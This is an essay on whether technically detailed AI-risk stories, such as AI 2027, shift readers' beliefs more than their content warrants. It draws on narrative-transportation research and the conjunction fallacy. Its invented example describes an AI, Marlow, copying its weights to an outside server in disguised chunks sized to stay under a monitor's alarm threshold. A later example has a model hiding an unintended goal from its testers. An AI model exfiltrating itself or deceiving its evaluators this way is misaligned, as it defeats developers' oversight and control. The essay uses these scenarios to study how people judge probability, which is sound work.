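# Do realistic AI stories persuade more than they should? Technical detail, absorption and belief

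## What would it mean for an AI story to persuade too much?

Narrative persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs or attitudes that results from reading, hearing or watching a story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) complained that researchers had spent half a century studying advocacy and had almost ignored stories, although people give far more of their waking attention to novels, films and television than to advocacy. Stories about advanced AI are a recent and difficult case because many describe a future that some researchers consider possible, and their writers include real research methods, plausible numbers and familiar institutions. A reader who finishes such a story more worried than before may have learned something about AI, or may only have had a vivid experience.

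A short invented example shows why it is hard to tell which. Here is a bare version:

> An AI system copied itself out of the company that had built it. Its developers noticed too late to stop it.

And here is the same event with technical detail:

> The developers called the system Marlow. At night it ran the company's training experiments, which required a password to a storage server that the company shared with an outside testing firm. On 3 March Marlow began to copy its own weights, the numbers that made up the model, to that server. They came to just under two terabytes. It split them into half-gigabyte pieces and named the pieces after failed experiments. It sent 180 gigabytes a day, below the 200 that would have set off the network monitor's alarm. On the eleventh day Marlow sent the last piece, and a rented cluster in Rotterdam put the pieces together and started the model. Ilse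 Brandt, who was on call that weekend, wondered why a failed experiment took up so much disk space.

Some of the added detail is true of the world outside the story. A trained model is a set of files, and a program with the right access can copy files, in pieces if need be. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes. A reader who did not know this has some reason to think escape more feasible than she had supposed. The date, Rotterdam and Ilse Brandt's weekend shift are not evidence of anything. The details that are hardest to judge matter to the plot and rest only on the author's word: that Marlow would try to leave, that a single alarm stood in its way, and that the alarm was set to go off at 200 gigabytes. The author could have set it at 20, and the copying would have taken more than three months. The story's correct arithmetic (eleven days at 180 gigabytes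 a day is 1,980 gigabytes) is not evidence for any of these details.

Technical verisimilitude is the appearance of technical truth that a story gains from accurate or plausible detail about how things work. Accurate details and well-chosen false ones can both produce it, and a reader without training in computing often cannot tell them apart. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), a classic paper on errors in probability judgment, quotes a line from the comic operetta *The Mikado* about details that give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

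Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, combining attention, mental imagery and feeling. Green and Brock took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe a less complete absorption, in which attention rises and falls during a story and readers keep drawing on their own experience. Verisimilitude is a property of the text, while transportation is a state of the reader, and either can occur without the other. A network engineer may find the Marlow passage accurate but dull, and a fairy tale may absorb a child who knows that wolves do not talk.

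Credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces it as the strength of a belief, for cases where "I believe it" or "I don't" is too coarse. Those two answers are too coarse to describe most people's view of an AI escape.

### Full story, causal route and outcome

One law of probability governs everything that follows. The conjunction rule states that two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone:

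P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a friend comes late to dinner on 30 evenings out of 100, and traffic held her up on 20 of those 30. Then "she comes late and traffic held her up" is true on 10 fewer evenings than "she comes late", even though traffic is a very natural explanation for lateness. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule holds whether or not the two claims are independent.

In a long story the effect accumulates. If a story contains twenty details, and each has a 90% chance of being right given that all the earlier ones are, the whole story has about a 12% chance of being right.

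It therefore helps to ask which claim a reader believes when she "believes" a story. The full story is the claim that everything happens as narrated, including the eleven days and the cluster in Rotterdam. The causal route is the claim that the outcome comes about by the general mechanism the story shows: here, an AI system uses access that it holds for its ordinary work to copy itself out, slowly enough to stay under the monitor's threshold. The outcome is the claim that the story's end result happens, by whatever route. A copy of an AI system ends up running where its developers cannot stop it. That could also come about if a thief took the weights and lost control of them, or if the system talked an employee into helping. Whenever the full story happens, so does the causal route, and whenever the causal route happens, so does the outcome. Hence

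P(full story) ≤ P(causal route) ≤ P(outcome)

Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar distinction about his own work. He is the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* he grants that "the more claims you add on, the less likely it gets". He thinks the probability of exactly that scenario is extremely small, but still expects broad similarities between it and what happens. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, adds that the real future will contain some strange and important events, so a forecast without any is unrealistically smooth. Yet including a few specific strange events would have made the story feel more realistic while making it less likely to come true.

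Suppose a reader has just finished the bare version of the escape and puts the outcome at 4%. The bare story adds almost nothing to the outcome, so she can reasonably put that story at 3%. The causal route in the Marlow passage has not occurred to her, but she would give it 1% if someone described it. Then she reads the detailed version. Her credence in the full story, with its dates and names, is far below one in a million, as it should be. But her credence in the causal route has risen from 1% to 4% while her credence in all other routes has stayed at 3%, so her credence in the outcome has risen from 4% to 7%.

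Although the detail has made the narrated events less probable, it has made her more inclined to expect their result. This does not violate the laws of probability, because at every moment she is at least as confident in the outcome as in the route, and at least as confident in the route as in the full story. She would have broken the conjunction rule if she had, at any one time, rated the whole Marlow story as more probable than the claim that some AI escapes.

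She may still have made a less visible mistake. The outcome's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, and most of those routes make poor stories. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overrate futures that suit a plot and may dismiss a dull one as far-fetched. He calls this "good-story bias". An escape could have a dull beginning, such as a contractor leaving a backup on an unprotected server. Nobody in the Marlow passage mentions that possibility, and her 3% for all other routes may be too low or too high because she has never given them the attention she gave Marlow.

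### The warranted change

A rise of three points is too large if it exceeds the warranted change, which is the change in credence that the information and arguments in a text justify. Imagine two readers who both go from 4% to 7%. One sells insurance and had thought of an AI as a machine in a basement. She has learned that a model is a set of files and that a system that runs experiments may need passwords to do so. Three points might be a fair response to that. Tversky and Kahneman accept a similar use of scenarios, to stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they call scenarios highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probabilities.

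The other reader designs storage systems for an AI company. He already knew every fact in the passage and had considered every argument, so the warranted change in his belief is about zero. If his belief changed because he can now picture the cluster in Rotterdam starting up, the story has persuaded him too much.

The warranted change in credence can also be negative. Marlow's escape depends on a shared server, an alarm with a convenient threshold, and eleven days when nobody checks the disk. A reader who had imagined that escape would take seconds might reasonably conclude that developers have more chances to catch it than she thought. If her credence stayed the same, it would be too high.

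Most writers use Bayesian reasoning as the general standard, and *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes it as the primary model of how people ought to update their beliefs. A person who learns something drops to zero every possibility that it rules out, then scales up the remaining possibilities by a common factor until they add up to 100%. This is difficult to apply to a story because it is hard to say what the reader has learned. She has learned that somebody wrote the passage, plus whatever true facts she picked up from it or could check, but not that Marlow escaped, because Marlow doesn't exist. A competent author can write a smooth account of an escape whether real escapes are likely or next to impossible.

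Under this standard, the right probability can differ from reader to reader. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people with different knowledge must be free to assign different probabilities to the same event. Bayesians also disagree about starting credences. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent set, while objective Bayesians also require them to be unbiased, meaning spread roughly evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. So a reader's final probability does not by itself show whether a story persuaded them too much. A reader who ends at 40% may have made no mistake, while one who ends at 4% may have moved too far. The model is also idealised. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* objects that it ignores the drawbacks of changing one's mind, when people may fear ostracism or the embarrassment of admitting an error. Someone with these fears can read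 a story full of good information and move too little.

So a persuasive effect does not by itself show a mistake. Suppose an experimenter gives the bare version to 500 people and the detailed version to 500 others, and the second group scores three points higher on the outcome. *Change My View?* (2026) describes two old traditions in the study of persuasion, a dialectical one about what should move a rational person and a rhetorical one about what moves actual audiences. The experimenter has shown that the detail persuades, which answers only the rhetorical question. To answer the dialectical one, she would have to know how many of the three points the new facts justify. She could get closer by giving another group the same facts as a plain list. Or she could add only names and dates, which carry no information about AI, and see whether credence still rises.

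### Short stories, novels and narrated forecasts

This problem arises with short stories, novels and narrated forecasts, which set out a sequence of future events as though reporting them. All three can count as narratives in the sense that Green and Appel use, following the communication researcher Michael Dahlstrom: they have characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link the events. The characters need not be human, so a text like AI 2027 can qualify even though its only named players, according to the essay *ai 2027 as sci fi*, are the United States, China, their leading AI companies and the AIs.

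Readers and critics disagree about which of these texts are fiction, and the wording alone cannot settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) finds no feature of style or syntax that marks a work as fictional, since writers of fiction and nonfiction can imitate each other, as when a novelist adds footnotes. Some philosophers therefore look to the author. John Searle held that a writer of fiction pretends to assert things, with no intent to deceive. Kendall Walton looked instead to how a text is used, and counted as fiction whatever serves as a prop in a game of make-believe. Narrated forecasts fit neither account well. Kokotajlo says that his team wrote its best guess, then had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite it to be more engaging. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), calls the result "rigorously researched science fiction",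 and Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review, recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction.

Other authors say they are not making predictions. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an investment firm's memo about mass white-collar unemployment, opens with a statement that it is a scenario, and *Europe 2031* (2026), about Europe falling behind in AI, is described as "disciplined imagination, not a prediction". Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, doubts that such notices help. He once published a book of hypothetical scenarios and told his readers not to base decisions on it, but they still asked him for advice.

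Labeling a story as fiction or nonfiction may matter little to how absorbed readers become, since Green and Brock's theory assumes that transportation works the same way for both. But the label matters a good deal to how much readers should change their beliefs. Unlike whoever made up Marlow, an informed author who sincerely offers a scenario as a best guess is giving testimony, and readers should give it as much weight as the author's knowledge and track record deserve.

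## How does absorption in a story change what people believe?

Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller whose journey "makes some aspects of the world of origin inaccessible", including facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock built their theory of narrative transportation on this claim. A reader who is following Marlow's copying from night to night, and wondering whether Ilse Brandt will look at the disk, may not notice somebody coming into the room. She may also forget, while she reads, that the network at her own office has more than one alarm.

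With fewer such facts in mind, she does less counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock rely here on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who suggested that people believe by default what they read or hear and that disbelieving takes extra effort. An absorbed reader has little attention left for that effort, and making it would interrupt a story she is enjoying. Stories also usually imply their conclusions without stating them, as the Marlow passage does with the idea that AI systems will try to escape, so they give her few sentences to object to.

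According to the theory, absorption might change beliefs for two more reasons. Picturing a scene and feeling something about it is a little like living through it, and direct experience can shape attitudes strongly. Readers may also grow fond of a character and give that character's opinions more weight. Ilse Brandt gets a single sentence in the Marlow passage, but a novel could make her the person whose warnings readers trust most.

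Persuasion by argument works differently. According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, one of the two dominant theories of persuasion when Green and Brock wrote, people who are willing and able to think about a message check its arguments against what they know. Others rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Green and Brock call the checking of arguments divergent because people draw on their own opinions and experience, whereas in transportation all their attention converges on the story.

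If they are right, absorbed readers should be worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Green and Appel describe evidence for this from Krause and Rucker (2020), who found that people process arguments less when a story contains them. A story may therefore persuade better than plain facts when the arguments are weak, and worse when they are strong. A reader could change their beliefs more than is warranted by a poor argument about AI escape, and less than is warranted by a good one.

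Researchers have also found that absorbed readers can still be critical. Green and Appel point out that a reader may argue with a character while accepting the story as a whole. She could disagree with an overconfident developer in an AI novel and never question the author's account of how the system escaped. Readers whose personal experience contradicts the story may also turn critical and lose their absorption, as the storage engineer might on reaching Marlow's convenient alarm.

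### "Murder at the Mall"

To test the theory, Green and Brock measured absorption with their Transportation Scale. It has 15 items, each rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), so totals run from 15 to 105. Eleven items apply to any story, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Some of these are scored in reverse, including one about the reader's mind wandering. The other four measure how vividly the reader pictured particular characters.

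Most of the experiments used "Murder at the Mall", nine pages adapted from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. In this true story, a college student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Green and Brock also wrote a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. Among 38 students, the murder version scored 73.94 on the scale and the clown version 62.31, so scores on the scale do depend on what happens in a story.

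In Experiment 1, 97 students read about the murder and then answered questions about the real world. Green and Brock tested whether absorbed readers held more story-consistent beliefs, meaning beliefs about the real world that agree with what a story states or implies. A reader might conclude from the story that malls are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need supervision, or that the world is unjust, although Nuland was writing about the physiology of dying and makes no claims about crime rates or psychiatric care.

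Two of the questions are especially relevant to AI stories because they are about how often something happens. One was how often somebody in the United States is stabbed to death, with eight answers from every ten minutes to every month. The other was how likely a stabbing death was at an Ohio mall, with answers from once every 50 years to once a week. Green and Brock combined the answers into an index, on which the more absorbed half of the readers averaged 11.35 and the less absorbed half 10.26. The gap is about one step on one of the two questions, which is modest compared with the spread of answers within each half. In a random pair with one reader from each half, the more absorbed reader would have the higher score roughly 62% of the time.

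The same gap appeared in Experiment 2 (11.12 against 10.22, among 69 students), where it narrowly missed statistical significance, and in Experiment 3 (11.56 against 10.78, among 274). Chance is unlikely to explain all three results together. If the story caused the gap, it persuaded these readers too much, because one murder is almost no evidence of how often murders happen in a country that size. Readers who thought the murder was fictional had even less reason to revise their estimates.

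### Did absorption cause the beliefs?

These comparisons cannot establish that it did. Green and Brock also split each group of readers at its median score, which throws away information. A reader who scored 73 counts the same as one who scored 95. The dividing line also moves with the sample, so someone who scored 74 would have counted as highly transported in Experiment 1, where the median was 72, but not in Experiment 3, where it was 76. This problem is fairly small because Green and Brock also analysed the full range of scores from the three experiments together and found the same pattern.

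A larger problem is that readers were not assigned to different levels of absorption. A student who already thought stabbings were common may have found the story more gripping for that reason. The absorption scale also includes an item on which readers say whether the events are relevant to their everyday lives, and a person who expects violence at malls has good reason to say yes. The scale may therefore partly measure the belief it is supposed to predict.

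Green and Brock ran a further study with 50 students to address the first objection. They asked about the students' beliefs five to nine weeks before the reading session and again after it. The earlier beliefs did not significantly predict how absorbed a student became, but absorption did predict a shift towards the story's views on psychiatric patients and on whether the world is just. This makes it less likely that prior belief fully explains the results, although 50 people are too few to rule out a weak link between prior belief and absorption. Some other trait, such as a general readiness to go along with a text, could still produce both the absorption and the shift. Green and Brock did not report a shift in how often students thought stabbings happen.

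A proper test requires changing how absorbed people are, which proved difficult. In Experiment 2, some students had to imagine themselves as the older sister, some just had to pay attention, and some had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (a child of nine or ten). Looking for hard words lowered absorption only slightly, and several students said they had tried to do it but got caught up in the story. In Experiment 3, telling people to imagine themselves as the sibling made no difference either.

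Experiment 4, with 258 students, succeeded with a milder story. In "Two Were Left", a boy and his dog drift on an iceberg without food. Each could kill the other to survive, but neither does, and a pilot rescues them. Students told to look for difficult words scored 58.97 on the Transportation Scale, compared with 63.81 for those who read normally. They also agreed less with the story's outlook, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for normal readers. Students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so its effect on those looking for difficult words was less than half its effect on normal readers.

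This is the paper's best evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but it has two weaknesses. First, the readers who hunted for words understood the story slightly less well, and the difference in beliefs became statistically uncertain under one of two adjustments for comprehension. Second, the beliefs were about friendship and loyalty, for example whether "a person should lay down their life for their best friend". Green and Brock did not ask how often anything happens in this experiment, the only one in which they succeeded in changing absorption.

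Their evidence on counterarguing is also indirect. At the end of Experiment 2, students went back through "Murder at the Mall" and circled "false notes", passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.13, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed half. That fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but readers who keep noticing false notes will also find it hard to become absorbed. Green and Brock had too few participants to test whether having fewer doubts explained the readers' beliefs.

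### The fiction label

Each experiment also varied what students believed about the story's origin. Some thought "Murder at the Mall" came from a newspaper, and others thought it came from a fiction magazine. In Experiment 3, another group thought it was a doctor's dream, published in the proceedings of a conference on dreams. Across the full samples, the supposed origin had no significant effect on absorption or on the beliefs that Green and Brock measured.

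In the first three experiments, however, about a third of the students could not say afterwards which label they had seen. The most common mistake was to remember fiction as fact, perhaps because vivid mental pictures resemble memories of real events. Among students who remembered correctly, the results were inconsistent. In Experiment 1, fiction readers gave higher estimates of violence, while in Experiment 2, readers of the supposed newspaper report wanted more restrictions on psychiatric patients.

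In Experiment 4, Green and Brock made the label harder to miss. Students had to mark whether the story was fact or fiction before they began, and nearly all of them still knew at the end. The label again made no difference. This was the clearest test of the label, but it used beliefs for which readers had little reason to care whether the story was true. The story was the one about the boy and his dog, and whether two starving friends on an iceberg ever existed has little bearing on whether loyalty matters. The label is more relevant to a belief about how often something happens, because an invented case, unlike a real one, isn't even slight evidence of that.

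### How large are the effects?

Several teams have pooled the studies that followed. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 76 articles that measured how absorbed people were. Absorption correlated at .44 with story-consistent attitudes, .31 with intentions and .26 with beliefs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Absorption therefore accounts for about 7% of the differences in belief between people (.26 squared). More absorbed people also tended to have fewer critical thoughts, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was fairly weak (−.20). Van Laer and colleagues suggest that readers may examine a story more carefully when it concerns them personally, as a story about AI may concern someone who fears for her job.

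These figures relate absorption to belief, so they raise the same doubts about cause as Green and Brock's first three experiments. Experimenters can more easily establish whether stories have any effect, because they can decide who gets one. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of .17 between exposure to a story and story-consistent beliefs, from 37 studies with 7,376 people. The correlation for attitudes was .19. Results were mixed on whether fiction and nonfiction differ in their effects.

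*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large analysis and covers film, television and radio. It pooled 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.32 standard deviations on beliefs and 0.28 on attitudes. A shift of 0.32 would put the average audience member's beliefs closer to the story's message than those of about 62% of the comparison group. Braddock and Dillard's .17 for beliefs is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

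Two findings suggest that a written AI story might have less effect. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, where people can stop paying attention, and the field effect was too small to distinguish from zero. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found an overall correlation of only .063 and no significant effect for stories in print. The print result is relevant because most of the scenarios that made AI risk a popular subject were written.

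These averages don't show whether a story persuades more than its content justifies. Testing that requires comparing the story with the same content in another form. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons. For beliefs, the stories' estimated advantage over plain messages was close to zero, at 0.008 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.32 to 0.34. The estimated advantage for attitudes was much larger, at 0.44, but even less certain.

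Statistics may even work better than stories for changing beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistical evidence had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narrative evidence had more influence on intentions. So existing research gives little support to the idea that people believe information more because it is told as a story, though it does not rule out a moderate effect. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they reach more people, since many who would watch a drama about a disease would never sit through a lecture on it.

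### Do the effects last?

Green and Brock measured beliefs in the same session as the reading, but they predicted that beliefs acquired from stories would last unusually long. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested the stronger prediction that a story's effect on beliefs grows with time. They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story about a student whose family and friends stage a mock kidnapping. The characters make 16 claims about the real world. Each claim had a true and a false version, and each reader saw eight true claims and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half the participants gave their opinions on a nine-point scale immediately after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

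False claims moved readers' beliefs 0.34 points away from the truth immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no reliable difference. Right after reading, people who had seen false claims were also less sure of their answers than people who had seen true ones, but two weeks later this difference had almost disappeared. By then, readers of false claims were further from the truth than people who had never read the story, and hardly less confident. Appel and Richter call the growing influence of the false claims a sleeper effect. They suggest that people forget where they read a claim before they forget the claim itself, so they stop discounting it for having come from a story.

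The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the title implies. Different people answered at the two times, and the significant result is for the gap between true and false claims, which widened partly because agreement with the true ones rose a little. Chance alone would produce a change as large as the one from 0.34 to 0.61 about one time in seven, judging by the published standard errors. Appel and Richter acknowledge that their data do not show what mental process produced the result, so they did not establish that absorption was responsible.

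Later research better supports the idea that stories' effects persist than the idea that they grow over time. Green and Appel cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Oschatz and Marker, which found that after a delay, stories still influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than other messages did, but had no significant advantage for beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations immediately after exposure and 0.20 when researchers measured it later, sometimes after months. Those averages come from different studies, but when researchers measured both short- and long-term effects in the same study, the effect nearly always shrank.

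In a 2012 study that Green and Appel describe, the communication researcher Michael Dahlstrom found that people were more likely to accept a claim as true if it changed what happened next in the story. The effect was still there two weeks later, and it did not depend on how absorbed people were. The alarm threshold in the Marlow passage is this kind of claim, because Marlow chooses its daily quota to stay below it. A reader might remember the threshold as a fact about AI companies long after forgetting Rotterdam, although the author made up both.

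Absorption may generally matter less for claims that characters state than for conclusions that readers draw from events. Green and Appel report experiments by Fazio and colleagues in which people picked up false facts regardless of how absorbed they were, and more from lists than from stories. An AI story usually contains both stated claims and events that readers draw conclusions from. A character may explain how model weights work, and the plot may lead readers to conclude that nobody would notice if they were stolen.

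### Attitudes and probabilities

Most of this research measures attitudes, intentions or general beliefs, and its results can easily be mistaken for evidence about credence. Suppose a reader's credence that an AI will escape is 4% both before and after she reads the Marlow passage. She may still come to support a law on who can access AI companies' servers, because she now has a clearer idea of what an escape would involve. An experimenter who asked only about the law would record successful persuasion, and might wrongly infer that the story had made an escape seem more likely.

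The meta-analyses cannot settle this question because they do not separate probability judgments from other beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues sort outcomes into six types, none of which is judged probability. A question about whether women need a Pap test and one about how often people get stabbed could both count as beliefs. The remaining evidence is a small number of studies that asked how common something is.

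Gibson and Zillmann (1994) compared accurate statistics about the consequences of carjackings with descriptions of individual cases. As Appel and Richter report it, the individual cases distorted people's impressions more after a week than immediately. In cultivation research, a long line of work on television, heavy viewers tend to overestimate how likely violence is. This research concerns years of viewing rather than a single story, and much of it is correlational. Green and Appel add that the bias is weaker when people think carefully before they answer.

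How stories end may also affect what people believe. In a 2008 study, Appel found that people who watched more crime fiction believed more strongly in a just world, presumably because fictional detectives usually catch the culprit. Watching many films in which the hero switches off the machine at the end could similarly make viewers worry too little about AI.

Even these studies covered events that happen regularly. Police record stabbings and carjackings, so there is a true figure to compare with a person's estimate, which one more vivid case can distort. Nobody can look up how often AI systems will copy themselves out of companies in the next ten years. To put a probability on that, a reader has to consider the different ways it could happen and judge each one, which neither the mall questions nor the carjacking questions required.

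## Why can a detailed future seem more probable than a bare one?

Nobody can calculate the probability that an AI system will escape, so readers can only estimate it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people in this position judge something easier, often without noticing, such as how well the event fits what they know about the people involved or how easily they can see what would cause it. Added detail can make an event fit better and its causes easier to see, but it can never make the event more probable. This is how they explained the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of claims more probable than one of its parts.

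Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an invented woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination as a student and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They gave 88 undergraduates eight statements about her to rank by probability, and 89% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable. They then tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people see this. When they cut the list to those two statements, 85% of 142 students still chose the longer one.

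Expertise in the subject did not help. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for whom shortness of breath is a typical symptom and partial paralysis a very unusual one. When both options were on the list, an average of 91% of the doctors across the cases ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one alone.

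### Details that fit and details that explain

In the Linda problem, people judge probability by resemblance. Another group of students ranked the same statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and their ranking almost exactly matched the ranking by probability (correlation .98). Being a feminist fits Linda's description, so adding it makes the whole statement fit better, even though it has nothing to do with working in a bank. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

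A detail can also make an event seem more probable by supplying a cause. In another problem, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, who was under police investigation. Some judged how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, while others judged how likely it was that he had killed one "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second claim is less probable, because he could have had other motives, such as revenge. Yet 50% of the students who saw it ranked it above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the killing without a motive.

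Tversky and Kahneman removed the causal link to check that it was responsible for the effect. They described a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% of 115 students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the figure fell to 29%.

The Marlow passage has details of both kinds. Naming the stolen pieces after failed experiments suits a cunning machine but hardly explains how it got out, while the password to a shared server does. Plots depend on details like the password because earlier events in a plot cause later ones. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added motive is most effective at making a scenario seem probable when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to people unprompted. Novelists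 look for much the same qualities in a plot twist.

### Floods, Poland and oil

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, the closest of their problems to stories about AI. In April 1982 they asked 245 students how likely several events were to happen in the following year. The students chose from nine answers, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half the students judged an outcome alone, and half judged the same outcome with a cause attached.

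That July they repeated the exercise with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The table shows the average answers to this problem and a similar one about oil.

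| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average. In each problem, people rated the detailed event as more probable than the bare one, which it cannot be, and the difference was statistically significant. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway. If so, a story about AI should raise readers' probability estimates most when it describes a route to the outcome that they would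 not have thought of.

The apparent size of the effects depends on the measure. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but the increase was only a third of a percentage point, or about one step on the nine-answer scale (from roughly 0.1% to 0.5%). Adding the earthquake moved the students' estimate by less than half a step. Tversky and Kahneman say that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not show how often people make such errors elsewhere.

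Each person saw only one version of a problem. Someone who sees both may notice that one contains the other and correct her answer, but people rarely see both in ordinary life. A reader of the Marlow passage, for example, doesn't see the bare claim beside it. Showing the versions to separate groups also prevents a misunderstanding. Someone who saw both might take "relations break down" to mean that they break down without an invasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that later became MIRI, points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters could not have made this mistake.

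A disadvantage of using separate groups is that each forecaster judged only one version, so none contradicted herself. Tversky and Kahneman call this result a conjunction error and reserve "fallacy" for people who see both versions and still rank them wrongly. The two groups' averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. The group that judged only the break in relations may have estimated too low a probability, or the group that also read about Poland may have estimated too high a one.

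Comparisons between groups can also mislead. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig calls such designs "strange animals" and cites work by Michael Birnbaum in which one group rated how large the number 9 is and another group rated 221. The number 9 got the higher rating, presumably because people compared it with other single digits. The forecasts are less open to this problem because both groups answered in percentages, and a figure such as 0.5% has a fixed meaning, unlike the word "large".

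### Seven likely steps

Most AI stories add more than one cause. Suppose a story has seven steps. A company lets a model run its training experiments. The model acquires a goal that its developers did not intend, hides the goal during testing, gets the password to an outside server and copies itself there without setting off an alarm. The copy runs for a month before anybody notices, and by then nobody can shut it down.

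Suppose too that each step is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability that every step so far has happened then falls from 80% after the first step to 64%, 51%, 41%, 33%, 26% and finally 21%.

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

A reader who considers each step as she reaches it will agree seven times that it would probably happen. She may well finish feeling that the whole story would probably happen, although its probability is only about 21%. If she put it at 60%, she would not break the conjunction rule, since 60% is lower than the 80% she gave each step, but her estimate would still be nearly three times too high.

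Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) report that people often overestimate the probability that several events will all happen. In the first experiment, more experience with the separate events helped people tell likelier combinations from less likely ones, but their estimates remained too high.

The probability of each step must be judged given that all the earlier ones have happened. A model that can hide a goal from its testers can probably also avoid setting off an alarm, so avoiding the alarm is more likely once the hiding has succeeded. Someone who judges each step in isolation and then multiplies the probabilities may therefore underestimate the story's probability.

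The 21% also applies only to this causal route. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. If there were seven independent routes to an escape, each with a 10% probability, the chance of at least one happening would be about 52%, more than twice that of the seven-step story. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), a draft chapter on catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky remarks that for a futurist such lists "make for an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

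### The case against futurists

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky uses these findings to warn about predictions of the future. He describes how people accept a whole package of claims because the author has supported one of them. In his example, someone describes a nanotechnology war in which China refuses to comply with an international control agreement and an arms race follows. Yudkowsky asks how the author knows that the country will be China. He advises readers to ask where each detail came from, taking them one at a time.

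He also advises people to be wary of the word "and". He says the forecasters who read about Poland should have cut their estimates by "a factor of four, at least". Their average was about 3.4 times the other group's, and the ratios for the flood and for oil were only 1.4 and 1.6. But these ratios are minimum corrections, because dividing by them would only make the detailed version as probable as the bare one. If half of all breaks in relations would happen without an invasion of Poland, and the other group's estimate was right, the forecasters should have divided theirs by nearly seven.

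No fixed penalty can suit every detail, however. What a detail costs depends on how likely it is given the rest of the story:

P(outcome and detail) = P(outcome) × P(detail given outcome)

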